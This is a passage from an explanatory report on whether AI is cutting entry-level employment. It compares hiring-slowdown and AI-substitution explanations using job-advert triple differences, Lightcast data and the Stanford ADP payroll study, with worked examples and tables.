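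They also measured ageing out and switching between exposure groups, and report that neither changed meaningfully over the period. This is a weak reply to Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose argument does not depend on a change in the rate of ageing out. In the imaginary occupation, a quarter of the youngest group ages out every year both before and during the freeze, but during the freeze nobody replaces them.

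They reply more directly that firms in the sample cut hiring of exposed young workers, but not of other kinds of worker, below the rate needed to replace those who leave or age out. A general slowdown also pushes hiring of a young group below that rate, as the example with 440 hires shows, so this does not by itself show that something targeted the young. The comparison with young workers in less exposed occupations is more informative. They age out too, yet their number grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed fifths. Employment in those occupations grew at every age, with no clear ordering from young to old, whereas a general freeze should have left an age gap there as well.

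Two features of the data reduce this effect. Many people in less exposed occupations start before 22, so workers turning 22 partly refill the 22-to-25 group there. The ADP sample, which leaves out firms that closed, also shows faster growth than national statistics do. This second feature applies to both exposed and less exposed occupations, so it cannot easily explain why they differ.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test in two ways whether different starting ages explain the gap in young employment between more and less exposed jobs. If they do, the gap should shrink or reverse at ages 18 to 21, when people in less exposed jobs are starting out and most need new openings. Instead, the pattern at those ages resembles the one at 22 to 25, although the sample is smaller and the numbers vary more. The gap also should not appear among occupations that mostly do not require a degree, where starting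 ages are more alike. But in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, young employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

The result for graduate jobs gives less support to the AI explanation. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young employment fell overall and differed much less by AI exposure. That is roughly what one would expect if something had hurt graduate hiring in general and AI exposure had added little. A full explanation has to account for both this smaller gap and the failure of the starting-age explanation in occupations where degrees are rare.

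### How young workers fare in ordinary downturns

The arithmetic assumes that employers cut hiring by the same share at every age, but they usually cut the young more. Haltiwanger, Hyatt and McEntarfer (2018) studied this in *Who Moves Up the Job Ladder?*, using earnings records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover more than 65 million workers a quarter in 28 states. They sorted firms by revenue per worker and tracked workers' moves between firms from 2003 to 2011. They use "job ladder" to mean the tendency of workers to move from less productive, lower-paying firms to better ones.

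Young people make many of the moves from less productive to more productive firms. Workers under 25 made up 16 percent of the workforce but 37 percent of the net flow out of the least productive firms to other employers, and 29 percent of the net flow into the most productive. When unemployment rises, these moves become less common, and hiring falls most for workers under 25. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that, for a given rise in unemployment, the hiring rate of under-25s dropped three to four times as much as that of people aged 45 and over.

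This supports the general-slowdown explanation in two ways. If firms cut hiring more for young people than for others, the youngest group would shrink faster than c × T ÷ 4 suggests when c is the overall fall in hiring. The study also supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's point that entry-level openings disappear when experienced people stop moving up. They cite the study and say the loss among 22-to-25-year-olds is exactly what the theory predicts.

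The same study explains less well why young workers have lost the most ground since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. Haltiwanger and colleagues also found that hiring of less-educated workers responded more to unemployment than hiring of graduates did. At the least productive firms, the response was more than twice as strong for people without a high school diploma as for people with a bachelor's degree. An ordinary downturn should therefore do the most harm in occupations that employ few graduates, which are mostly the less exposed ones. The comparison is not exact, because the education results exclude everyone under 25 and rest on a single large recession. Mass layoffs in that recession also put many young workers out of work, whereas layoffs have been low since 2022.

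In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens attribute young people's recent difficulties to the low-hire, low-fire market, in which firms put efficiency before expansion. They date the turn in the labour market to April 2023, when it was at its tightest. Between then and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with jobs fell by 2.2 percentage points and their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. Among 25-to-64-year-olds, the share with jobs rose slightly and the unemployment rate rose by 0.6 points.

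Their follow-up, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), relates young people's employment in each state and month to five factors, including job openings and the number of adverts listing AI skills. Rodgers and Kassens found that falling job openings mattered most, and that demand for AI skills accounted for roughly 45 percent of the fall in the share of 18-to-24-year-olds in work.

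That division does not settle the dispute between the two explanations. If employers stop advertising junior posts because AI can do the work, the method counts the resulting drop in job openings as part of the business cycle. The AI measure records employers' demand for people with AI skills, not their use of AI in place of people.

The estimates also leave much unexplained. The share of recent graduates in work fell by 3.2 points. In the model, job openings lowered it by 2.6 points and AI adverts by 0.8, but the decline of manufacturing raised it by 2.2. The five factors together therefore predict a fall of only about 1 point.

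A hiring freeze that treated everyone alike would hurt all new entrants to the workforce, whatever their schooling. In Rodgers and Kassens's figures, however, the share in work among new entrants with no more than a high school diploma rose by 0.8 points and their unemployment by only 0.2 points, while recent graduates' unemployment rose by 2 points. The Economic Policy Institute instead finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. This disagreement matters because a slowdown that largely spared young people without degrees would be less general than the cohort argument assumes.

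## Comparing junior and senior postings across occupations

Counting job adverts instead of workers avoids the ageing-out problem, but adverts of most kinds have fallen since 2022, so researchers still have to estimate how far junior adverts in AI-exposed occupations would have fallen without AI. They usually do this by comparing junior and senior adverts in more and less exposed occupations.

### Three invented cases

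Suppose that employers post 2,500 adverts a month before ChatGPT's release, and that one of three things then happens.

| Adverts a month | Before | After a uniform slowdown | After an uneven slowdown | After targeted substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, junior | 400 | 320 | 240 | 240 |
| Exposed, senior | 600 | 480 | 360 | 480 |
| Less exposed, junior | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Less exposed, senior | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

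In the uniform slowdown, employers cut every kind of advert by 20 percent. In the uneven slowdown, they cut both junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations by 40 percent, perhaps because higher interest rates hurt firms hiring in those occupations more, and all other adverts by 20 percent. Under targeted substitution, they cut all adverts by 20 percent, which leaves 320 junior adverts in exposed occupations, and then use AI to do the work of 80 of those jobs.

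A difference-in-differences is the change over time in an affected group minus the change in a comparison group. Here it is the change in junior adverts in exposed occupations minus the change in junior adverts in less exposed ones. A triple difference also subtracts the same quantity for seniors:

triple difference = (exposed juniors − less exposed juniors) − (exposed seniors − less exposed seniors)

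Each term is a percentage change. Under targeted substitution, the result is (−40 + 20) − (−20 + 20) = −20 percentage points.

| | Uniform slowdown | Uneven slowdown | Targeted substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple change, exposed juniors | −20% | −40% | −40% |
| Difference-in-differences, juniors | 0 | −20 points | −20 points |
| Difference-in-differences, seniors | 0 | −20 points | 0 |
| Triple difference | 0 | 0 | −20 points |

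The uneven hiring slowdown and targeted AI substitution produce the same fall in junior adverts and the same difference-in-differences for juniors, so only the senior adverts can distinguish between them.

Some studies compare juniors with seniors only in exposed occupations. That would be enough to separate these three cases, unless employers cut junior postings more than senior ones in every occupation, as they may in an ordinary slowdown. The triple difference removes that pattern too, because it also appears in the less exposed occupations.

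### The same calculation as a regression

With hundreds of occupations and dozens of months, researchers estimate the triple difference by regression. In a common form, V is the number of adverts in occupation o, at seniority level s, in month t:

ln V(o,s,t) = θ × Junior(s) × Exposed(o) × After(t) + A(o,s) + B(o,t) + C(s,t) + error

Junior, Exposed and After each equal 1 or 0, so their product is 1 only for junior adverts in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient θ is the triple difference in logarithms, and e^θ − 1 converts it to a percentage change. A, B and C are fixed effects, which control for everything that is constant within a unit or common to all units in a period.

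| Fixed effect | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: occupation by seniority | Lasting differences in the number of adverts | Software firms always advertise more senior than junior jobs |
| B: occupation by month | Anything that changes junior and senior adverts in an occupation alike | Higher interest rates reduce all recruitment in software |
| C: seniority by month | Anything that changes junior adverts in all occupations alike | Employers everywhere stop recruiting beginners first |

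After these controls, θ measures only changes that affected juniors more than seniors, and by a wider margin in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Under targeted substitution, the senior part is zero, so θ is ln(240 ÷ 400) − ln(800 ÷ 1,000) = −0.288, or a 25 percent drop. This is because employers gave AI 80 of the remaining 320 jobs. The −20 points above measure the same 80 jobs against the original 400.

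An event study replaces the After indicator with one for each month or quarter. It gives one estimate per period, relative to a chosen base period, so researchers can see when a gap opened.

Finer fixed effects rule out more alternative explanations but leave less variation to compare. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, gives each combination of role, seniority and quarter its own fixed effect, which leaves only differences between firms. This removes anything that affected junior programmers at all firms alike, such as a slump in technology hiring, but it would also remove any effect of AI shared by all firms.

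### How the comparison can mislead

The numbers under targeted substitution could have a different cause. If employers in exposed occupations have always cut junior adverts by 40 percent in a slowdown that cuts everything else by 20 percent, the four groups end up at 240, 480, 800 and 400, and the triple difference is −20 points even without AI. Fixed effects cannot remove this extra sensitivity, because it is specific to the group that the method treats as affected by AI. The best check is to calculate the triple difference for an earlier slowdown. If it was just as negative then, relative to the size of the slowdown, AI is not needed to explain it now.

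The method also uses senior adverts to estimate what would have happened without AI, but AI may change demand for seniors too. If it replaced a quarter of the remaining jobs at both levels in exposed occupations, junior adverts would fall from 320 to 240 and senior adverts from 480 to 360. These are the same numbers as in the uneven slowdown, and they give a triple difference of zero. A zero is therefore evidence against AI replacing juniors in particular, but not against AI reducing demand for both.

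Like the junior share, θ can fall because senior recruitment grows. It would again be −0.288 if AI led firms to advertise for 640 seniors instead of 480 and had no effect on the 320 junior adverts.

Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for entry-level staff. If these forecasts are right and AI reduces hiring at both levels, the triple difference will understate how many junior jobs AI removes.

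The choice between counts, logs and shares can matter as much as the choice of comparison group. In counts, the uniform slowdown removes 80 junior and 120 senior adverts from exposed occupations, and 200 and 100 from the others. The triple difference is then (−80 + 200) − (−120 + 100) = +140 adverts, which wrongly suggests that something protected junior postings in exposed occupations. Under targeted substitution it is still +60. This happens because the groups start at different sizes, and an equal percentage cut removes more adverts from a larger group.

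Taking logs solves this problem but creates two others. Zero has no logarithm, so any combination of occupation, place and month without junior adverts drops out of the calculation, even if AI is the reason they disappeared. Unless researchers weight the data, a combination with 5 adverts counts as much as one with 5,000.

Lambert and Schindler measure junior recruitment by the junior share of adverts, but changes in that share depend on its starting level. Suppose a slowdown cuts junior adverts by 30 percent and senior adverts by 10 percent in every occupation. The triple difference in log adverts is zero. But the junior share falls from 40 to 34.1 percent in one occupation and from 90 to 87.5 percent in another. If the first occupation is the one exposed to AI, the 3.4-point difference between the two falls looks like an effect of AI.

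### Studies that use Lightcast's seniority label

Iscenko and Curto Millet plot junior and senior adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Both fell roughly in parallel from their peak in spring 2022, and junior adverts levelled off sooner. If employers had been replacing juniors in particular, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones and kept falling.

Audoly and colleagues reach a similar result with an event study covering 2018 to 2025. They count an occupation as exposed to AI if it scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, using a score from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, that takes into account which tasks people already use AI to automate. In exposed occupations, the gap between junior and senior adverts fluctuates without a clear trend after 2022.

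Neither comparison is a full triple difference, because both omit the comparison of juniors with seniors in less exposed occupations. The omission matters less than usual here. An ordinary slowdown tends to hurt juniors more, so the omission should have exaggerated AI's apparent effect on juniors in exposed occupations, yet these studies found no extra junior loss.

The seniority label is a bigger weakness. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, explain that Lightcast marks an advert as junior or senior only if its title or text contains clear seniority wording, and puts all others in an intermediate group. In their sample of 9.4 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, 87 percent are intermediate, 7 percent junior and 6 percent senior. Comparing junior and senior adverts therefore leaves out most adverts, including entry-level ones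 headed simply "accountant" or "software developer". If employers cut those first, neither the junior nor the senior line would show it.

Wang and colleagues study what employers ask for instead of how many adverts they post. They had one language model extract the tasks from each advert and another sort the tasks into the E0, E1 and E2 groups of the standard exposure score. They then split changes in the average exposure of adverts into three parts:

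- **Reallocation:** employers advertise fewer of the more exposed kinds of job.
- **Redesign:** employers advertise the same kinds of job but describe less exposed tasks.
- **Interaction:** what remains because both happen at once.

Suppose half of all adverts are for a job with exposure 0.6 and half are for one with exposure 0.2, so the average is 0.40. If the more exposed job falls to 40 percent of adverts, reallocation lowers the average by 0.04. If its share instead stays at half but its tasks change so that its exposure falls to 0.5, redesign lowers the average by 0.05. If both happen, the average falls by 0.08, to 0.32. The separate effects add up to a fall of 0.09, so the interaction is +0.01.

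Employers began moving senior recruitment away from AI-exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Since the third quarter of 2023, the three parts have contributed the following shares of the total movement, regardless of direction.

| Adverts | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

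The average AI exposure of senior adverts fell from 0.595 before ChatGPT to 0.571 afterwards, and that of junior adverts fell from 0.435 to 0.419. If AI were driving employers away from exposed junior work, the junior figure should have fallen more than the senior one. The decline also started early among senior adverts, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. But Wang and colleagues still find both reallocation and redesign within industries, so a retreat from industries that are sensitive to interest rates, such as finance, cannot be the whole cause. The decomposition has no comparison group unaffected by AI, so it can describe how recruitment changed but cannot show why.

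### Studies that find larger junior losses

In the World Bank study *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) compare occupations above and below the median on a score of how easily AI could substitute for the work. They hold general exposure to AI similar so that the comparison separates substitution from uses in which AI helps the worker. Across 285 million Lightcast adverts from early 2018 to mid-2025, adverts in the more substitutable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap was 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18 percent by the third.

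The difference-in-differences gap for junior work was 20 percent in jobs that do not require extensive experience and 18 percent in jobs that do not require an advanced degree. The average for all jobs is 12 percent, so adverts for more experienced people presumably fell less, which would make a triple difference negative. But most jobs do not require an advanced degree, so that group is only loosely entry-level. The loss was 40 percent in administrative support, where many workers are well past the start of their careers.

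Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, focus on software developers. They class adverts asking for three years' experience or less as junior and those asking for four or more as senior, and compare the twelve months before ChatGPT's release with the twelve months after. They estimate that junior adverts fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones (−0.151 in logs), and the estimate hardly changes when they control for job titles, city, firm size or industry.

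A slump in technology hiring could produce the same result, so Westby and colleagues add all other computer and mathematical occupations as a comparison. The triple difference is between −0.118 and −0.140, which means a further fall of 11 to 13 percent for junior software adverts. They also repeat the event study for mechanical engineers, whose work overlaps less with AI, and find no clear break around November 2022. That test cannot exclude a slump confined to technology, because such a slump would not have affected mechanical engineers either.

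In the same regression, junior adverts also fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones in the other computing occupations. That fall is at least as large as the extra loss in software, which Westby and colleagues emphasise. AI may have affected those occupations too, or technology employers may have been cutting beginners generally.

The software estimates are also hard to reconcile. Adding the further fall in software to the 14 percent fall in computing generally implies that junior software adverts fell by about 25 percent relative to senior ones, but the estimate from software alone is 14 percent. The two regressions use different samples, and the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on which is used.

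The regression estimate also depends on how the data are filtered and weighted. Westby and colleagues keep only combinations of job title, city region and month with at least five adverts. The number of these combinations fell from 2,795 in October 2022 to 1,485 a year later, so many of those with the fewest adverts dropped out of the calculation. Totals from the same sample imply that junior adverts fell by 70 percent between those two months and senior adverts by 57 percent, a fall of about 30 percent in junior adverts relative to senior ones. The regression estimate is 14 percent, partly because it averages a whole year. Giving small combinations the same weight as large ones may also contribute to the difference.

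The ratio of senior to junior software adverts changed by a similar amount at the start of the pandemic, when generative AI could not have been responsible. Shocks unrelated to AI can evidently change this ratio sharply, so the size of the 2022 change alone is not evidence that AI caused it.

### Why studies of the same adverts disagree

All these studies use Lightcast's US data. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, use the largest collection, 368 million adverts from 2016 to 2025. They compare occupations in the same metropolitan area, industry and month, and measure each occupation's exposure to AI by how much people use language models for its work. After ChatGPT's release, adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6 percent relative to those in less exposed occupations. They interpret this fall as an effect of AI.

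Cerina and colleagues find that junior adverts in AI-exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones. But that gap opened in 2021 and 2022, its trend did not change when ChatGPT was released, and differences in how suited jobs are to remote work account for it. They conclude that AI reduced recruitment in exposed occupations without changing the balance between junior and senior adverts.

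| Study | What it compares | Result for juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Adverts that Lightcast labels junior and senior, in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Roughly parallel fall; junior adverts level off sooner |
| Audoly and colleagues | The same labels, in occupations scoring at least 0.2 | No clear gap |
| Liu and colleagues | Jobs needing little experience, in more and less substitutable occupations | 20 percent relative fall |
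| Westby and colleagues | Software adverts asking for up to three years and for four or more | 14 percent relative fall |
| Cerina and colleagues | Junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations, over a longer period | Larger fall for juniors, but the gap opens before ChatGPT |

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. The World Bank study by Liu and colleagues compares junior work in one kind of occupation with junior work in another, while the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet compare juniors with seniors in the same occupations. If AI or interest rates reduced hiring at both levels in exposed occupations, Liu and colleagues would find a large junior loss, Iscenko and Curto Millet would find no junior loss relative to seniors, and both could be right.

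Westby and colleagues find a gap between junior and senior software adverts, while Audoly and colleagues find none across exposed occupations. The comparison group cannot explain this difference. Software may be unusual, but the definition of junior is probably part of the answer, because an employer who wants more experience can ask for more years in an advert without changing the job title.

Employers advertising software jobs asked for an average of 5.30 years' experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 years a year later. Westby and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, and only about 0.01 years to a change in the mix of titles.

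Small changes in experience requirements can produce a large measured effect. Suppose there are 100 junior and 200 senior adverts, and employers rewrite 10 of the junior ones to ask for four years instead of three. The counts become 90 and 210, and the change in junior relative to senior adverts is ln(0.90) − ln(1.05) = −0.154. This is almost exactly what Westby and colleagues estimate for software, but the number of jobs in the example has not changed. Lightcast's label would show no change here, since it depends on the wording about seniority, not the number of years.

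Which measure is better depends on the question. A graduate with one year's experience is worse off when an advert starts asking for four, and the label doesn't capture that. But employers also ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful, as confirmed by earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite, some of it by Modestino. A measure based on years therefore tends to show junior jobs disappearing in any slack market, with or without AI. It is evidence of AI substitution only if requirements rose more in AI-exposed occupations than the state of the market would explain.

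Evidence from other countries is closer to the label-based results. Rost and Stephany describe a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, online job adverts fell in occupations more exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. The fall was not significantly larger for junior than for senior vacancies.

### Adverts since late 2025

Most of this evidence covers years in which AI tools could draft text or code but could rarely finish a long task alone. Later adverts are a better test of how more capable systems affect hiring, and the 2022 slowdown is less likely to explain a gap between junior and senior postings that opens three years later.

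In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which carry out multi-step work by using other software. They treat the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025 as the event, and use 34.8 million Lightcast job adverts from 1,784 publicly listed companies.

They measure exposure by firm instead of by occupation, estimating how closely each firm's share price moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. Before the release, firms with higher and lower exposure had similar growth in adverts. Over the six months after it, a firm one standard deviation more exposed had 4.54 percent lower growth in non-senior adverts and 4.87 percent lower growth in adverts for jobs requiring less than six years' experience.

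Borri and colleagues find no statistically significant change for senior adverts, and the difference between senior and non-senior adverts is significant at the 5 percent level. This is a triple-difference estimate that compares more and less exposed firms rather than occupations. It is the clearest result in favour of targeted substitution in the posting data, although the non-senior category, "less than six years" of experience, includes many people who are no longer beginners.

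The exposure measure is indirect because share prices reflect what investors expect. A firm may score as exposed because investors think AI will damage its business, and a firm with worse prospects may recruit fewer juniors without using any agents. Borri and colleagues control for industry and firm characteristics, and find that highly exposed firms are later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings and to investors. But in a related analysis that does not depend on the Claude Code release, the largest effect by industry, 7.5 percent, is in health, where one would not expect agents to replace the most junior work.

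Indeed's data point the same way. In May 2026, US entry-level adverts were down 7.5 percent from a year earlier and senior adverts were up 14.7 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Entry-level adverts therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to senior ones in a year. The parallel decline that Iscenko and Curto Millet found in data ending in August 2025 gave no reason to expect this split. The Indeed figures combine all occupations, so they cannot show whether the split is wider where AI exposure is high. The same pattern would also appear if employers recruited experienced people first in an early recovery.

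## Comparing employment by age and AI exposure

The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* makes a similar comparison using ADP's payroll records instead of adverts. Its August 2026 revision changes the headline measure, how the study handles missing job titles, and the conclusion about education.

### How the study sorts workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the 3.5 to 5 million workers at their fixed set of firms into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and into fifths by the AI exposure of their occupation. They track headcount in each of the 30 combinations relative to November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The November 2025 version of their paper includes between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, includes only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few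 to split young workers reliably by occupation.

The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, construction labourers and plumbers. Registered nurses and lorry drivers are in the middle fifth, and software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth. Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers differs. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which publishes monthly updates from the same payroll source, the least exposed fifth had 6.4 percent of the workers in its sample in November 2022 and the most exposed had 38.3 percent.

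Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five measures of AI exposure other than the β score, including one based on what people ask Microsoft's chatbot to do. With each measure, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent.

The handling of missing job titles affects the results more. Earlier versions left out workers without a recorded title. The revision uses the worker's last known title or, if there is none, the next one recorded. With this method, employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth was 88 percent of its November 2022 level in June 2026. It was 92 percent with missing titles left unfilled and 93 percent with only past titles used to fill them.

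Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the method, since employment in the least exposed fifths grows in all three cases. But the fall in employment is 12 percent in one case and 7 or 8 percent in the others. Borrowing the next title lowers measured growth because it adds workers to November 2022 but none to June 2026, the last month in the data. It should lower growth in every exposure group, so it would distort the gap between groups less than the size of the fall.

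### The 19 percent shortfall

In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and 43% were in the other three fifths.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If the exposed group had also grown by 10 percent, it would have had about 63 workers. It had 51, which is 12 fewer, or 19 percent of 63. The same calculation in one line is:

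0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent

The number of young people employed in these occupations fell by 11 percent, mostly because firms hired fewer newcomers. The rest of the 19 percent shortfall reflects employment growth elsewhere. Total young employment in the sample hardly changed, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 percent at ages 35 to 40.

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group, which the sample may overstate. Total employment at the fixed set of firms rose 6.3 percent over the period, compared with 3.1 percent for national payrolls. If the sample overstates growth by the same proportion in exposed and less exposed jobs, the 19 percent gap is unaffected, but the true fall is larger than 11 percent and the true rise is smaller than 10 percent.

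Occupations also varied widely around the averages. Employment of young workers rose in about 30 percent of occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth.

The 19 percent figure measures something different from the 13 and 16 percent reported in earlier versions of the study, so the three figures do not show a steady worsening.

| Version | Data up to | Comparison | Result |
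|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within the same firm | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within the same firm | 16% |
| August 2026 | July 2025 | Two most and three least exposed fifths, simple headcounts | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most and three least exposed fifths, simple headcounts | 19% |

On a like-for-like basis, the figure rose from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the headcount measure because it requires no modelling choices, whereas the within-firm estimates were sensitive to how they processed the data. Unlike those estimates, however, the headcount measure does not remove the effect of a bad year at firms that employ many young people in AI-exposed jobs.

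The comparison also still depends on where we draw the line between more and less exposed jobs. Employment growth for young workers drops sharply after the third fifth. Relative to the least exposed fifth, it was 4 points higher in the second fifth and 1 point lower in the third, but 15 points lower in the fourth and 18 points lower in the most exposed. Drawing the line after the third fifth therefore gives the clearest contrast, though comparing only the top and bottom fifths gives nearly the same gap.

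### Experienced workers as a check

An occupation can shrink for many reasons besides AI, such as weaker demand for its output or offshoring. Most of these would also reduce employment among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use older workers in the same occupations as a placebo group, on which AI should have little effect.

For each age group, the estimates below show the average change in employment across occupations in each fifth of AI exposure, minus the average change in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The changes are measured from November 2022 to June 2026, and larger occupations count for more in the averages. The data come from firms present in the dataset since January 2018.

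| Age | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth | 95% range for the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −11 to +2 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −7 to +4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −6 to +6 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 | −3 to +9 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 | −7 to +5 |

The estimate is −17.9 points for ages 22 to 25 and 0.1 points for ages 35 to 40, a difference of −18 points. This is the kind of triple difference used for job adverts, with age in place of seniority. Unlike most of the advert studies, it shows a large employment loss specific to young workers.

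Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Firms that needed fewer programmers or customer service staff would not normally increase their number of experienced ones, so this growth is strong evidence against a collapse in demand for these occupations. It is much weaker evidence against a hiring freeze, which shrinks the youngest group first.

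Individual occupations show the same contrast. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. Customer service showed a similar pattern. Among stock clerks, who are less exposed to AI, employment trends hardly differed by age. Among health aides, employment grew fastest in the youngest group.

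The estimated gap for 22-to-25-year-olds is essentially unchanged when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. Cutbacks by technology firms that over-hired in the pandemic therefore don't account for it, and neither does a 2022 change in US tax law that made software development more expensive by ending the immediate deduction of its cost.

### The education problem

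Graduates make up a much larger share of workers in exposed occupations than in others. In the least exposed fifth, they make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation. Anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would therefore show up as a loss in AI-exposed work. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's share of college graduates, comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that have a similar share.

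| Gap at ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −17.9 (−25 to −11) | −19.3 (−26 to −13) |
| College share added | −9.1 (−19 to +1) | −5.9 (−21 to +9) |
| College share, interest-rate exposure and remote work added | −8.0 (−19 to +3) | −5.1 (−20 to +10) |

The estimate falls by half in the longer panel, where it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and by more than two thirds in the larger panel, where it is not significant. No other control reduces the estimate this much on its own, and this sensitivity is the study's weakest point.

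The 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets also become much wider. Holding education constant means comparing software developers roughly with teachers and chemists instead of cleaners and labourers, and few occupations combine many graduates with low exposure. The data are then compatible both with no effect of AI exposure and with an effect as large as the original estimate.

One reading of the smaller number is that education is a confounder, a separate cause that happens to be correlated with AI exposure. The pandemic disrupted the schooling and early training of people who graduated after it, and employers may have found them less prepared. Recent graduates had also been losing their advantage in the job market since before the pandemic. On this reading, AI would account for at most about 9 points.

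In the other reading, AI threatens graduate jobs in particular because language models are best at work that people learn from books and courses. Holding education constant would then remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

An invented example shows why the regression cannot distinguish the effect of pandemic schooling from that of AI. Suppose that 80 percent of workers in exposed occupations and 20 percent of those in less exposed ones do graduate jobs. Employment of young workers grows 15 points more slowly in graduate jobs than in others, and 9 points more slowly in exposed jobs than in less exposed jobs of the same kind. The raw gap is 9 + 15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18 points, and the gap with education held constant is 9. These figures are consistent with two explanations. If pandemic schooling caused the 15-point difference, AI accounts for 9 points of the raw gap. If AI caused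 that difference too, because the exposure score misses some of what AI can do in graduate work, AI accounts for all 18.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. But the lower estimate is a minimum for AI's effect only if nothing else affected exposed and less exposed jobs differently, and the gap between those groups had already changed sharply during the pandemic.

Controlling for education barely changes the estimates for workers over 30, so a cause other than AI would have to be one that hurt young graduates and spared older ones. Poor university preparation and a hiring freeze in graduate occupations both fit that pattern. But poor university preparation cannot explain the gap among occupations where few workers have degrees.

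Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This fits neither explanation well, since both imply that young graduates lost ground. However, unemployment figures would not capture graduates who took jobs below their qualifications, and the household survey that Fairlie and Wu use has a small sample for groups this narrow.

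Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become more cautious about ruling out worsening education as the cause. In November 2025 they said the pattern held both in occupations with many graduates and in those with few, and took this as a sign that education did not drive it. Using data through June 2026, they describe the differences in graduate occupations as muted and list education among the main reasons for doubt.

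### Uses that automate and uses that assist

If AI is reducing employment, the fall should be largest where people use AI to do the work rather than to help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the AI model Claude by occupational task and type of use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as writing a reply to a customer's complaint. It counts as augmentation, which they now call complementary use, if the user works on the task with the model, learns from it or has it check a draft.

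A single regression then relates employment growth in each occupation to its automation share, its complementary share and its total use of Claude. Each figure below is the change in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure, using the index's March 2025 release.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
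| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

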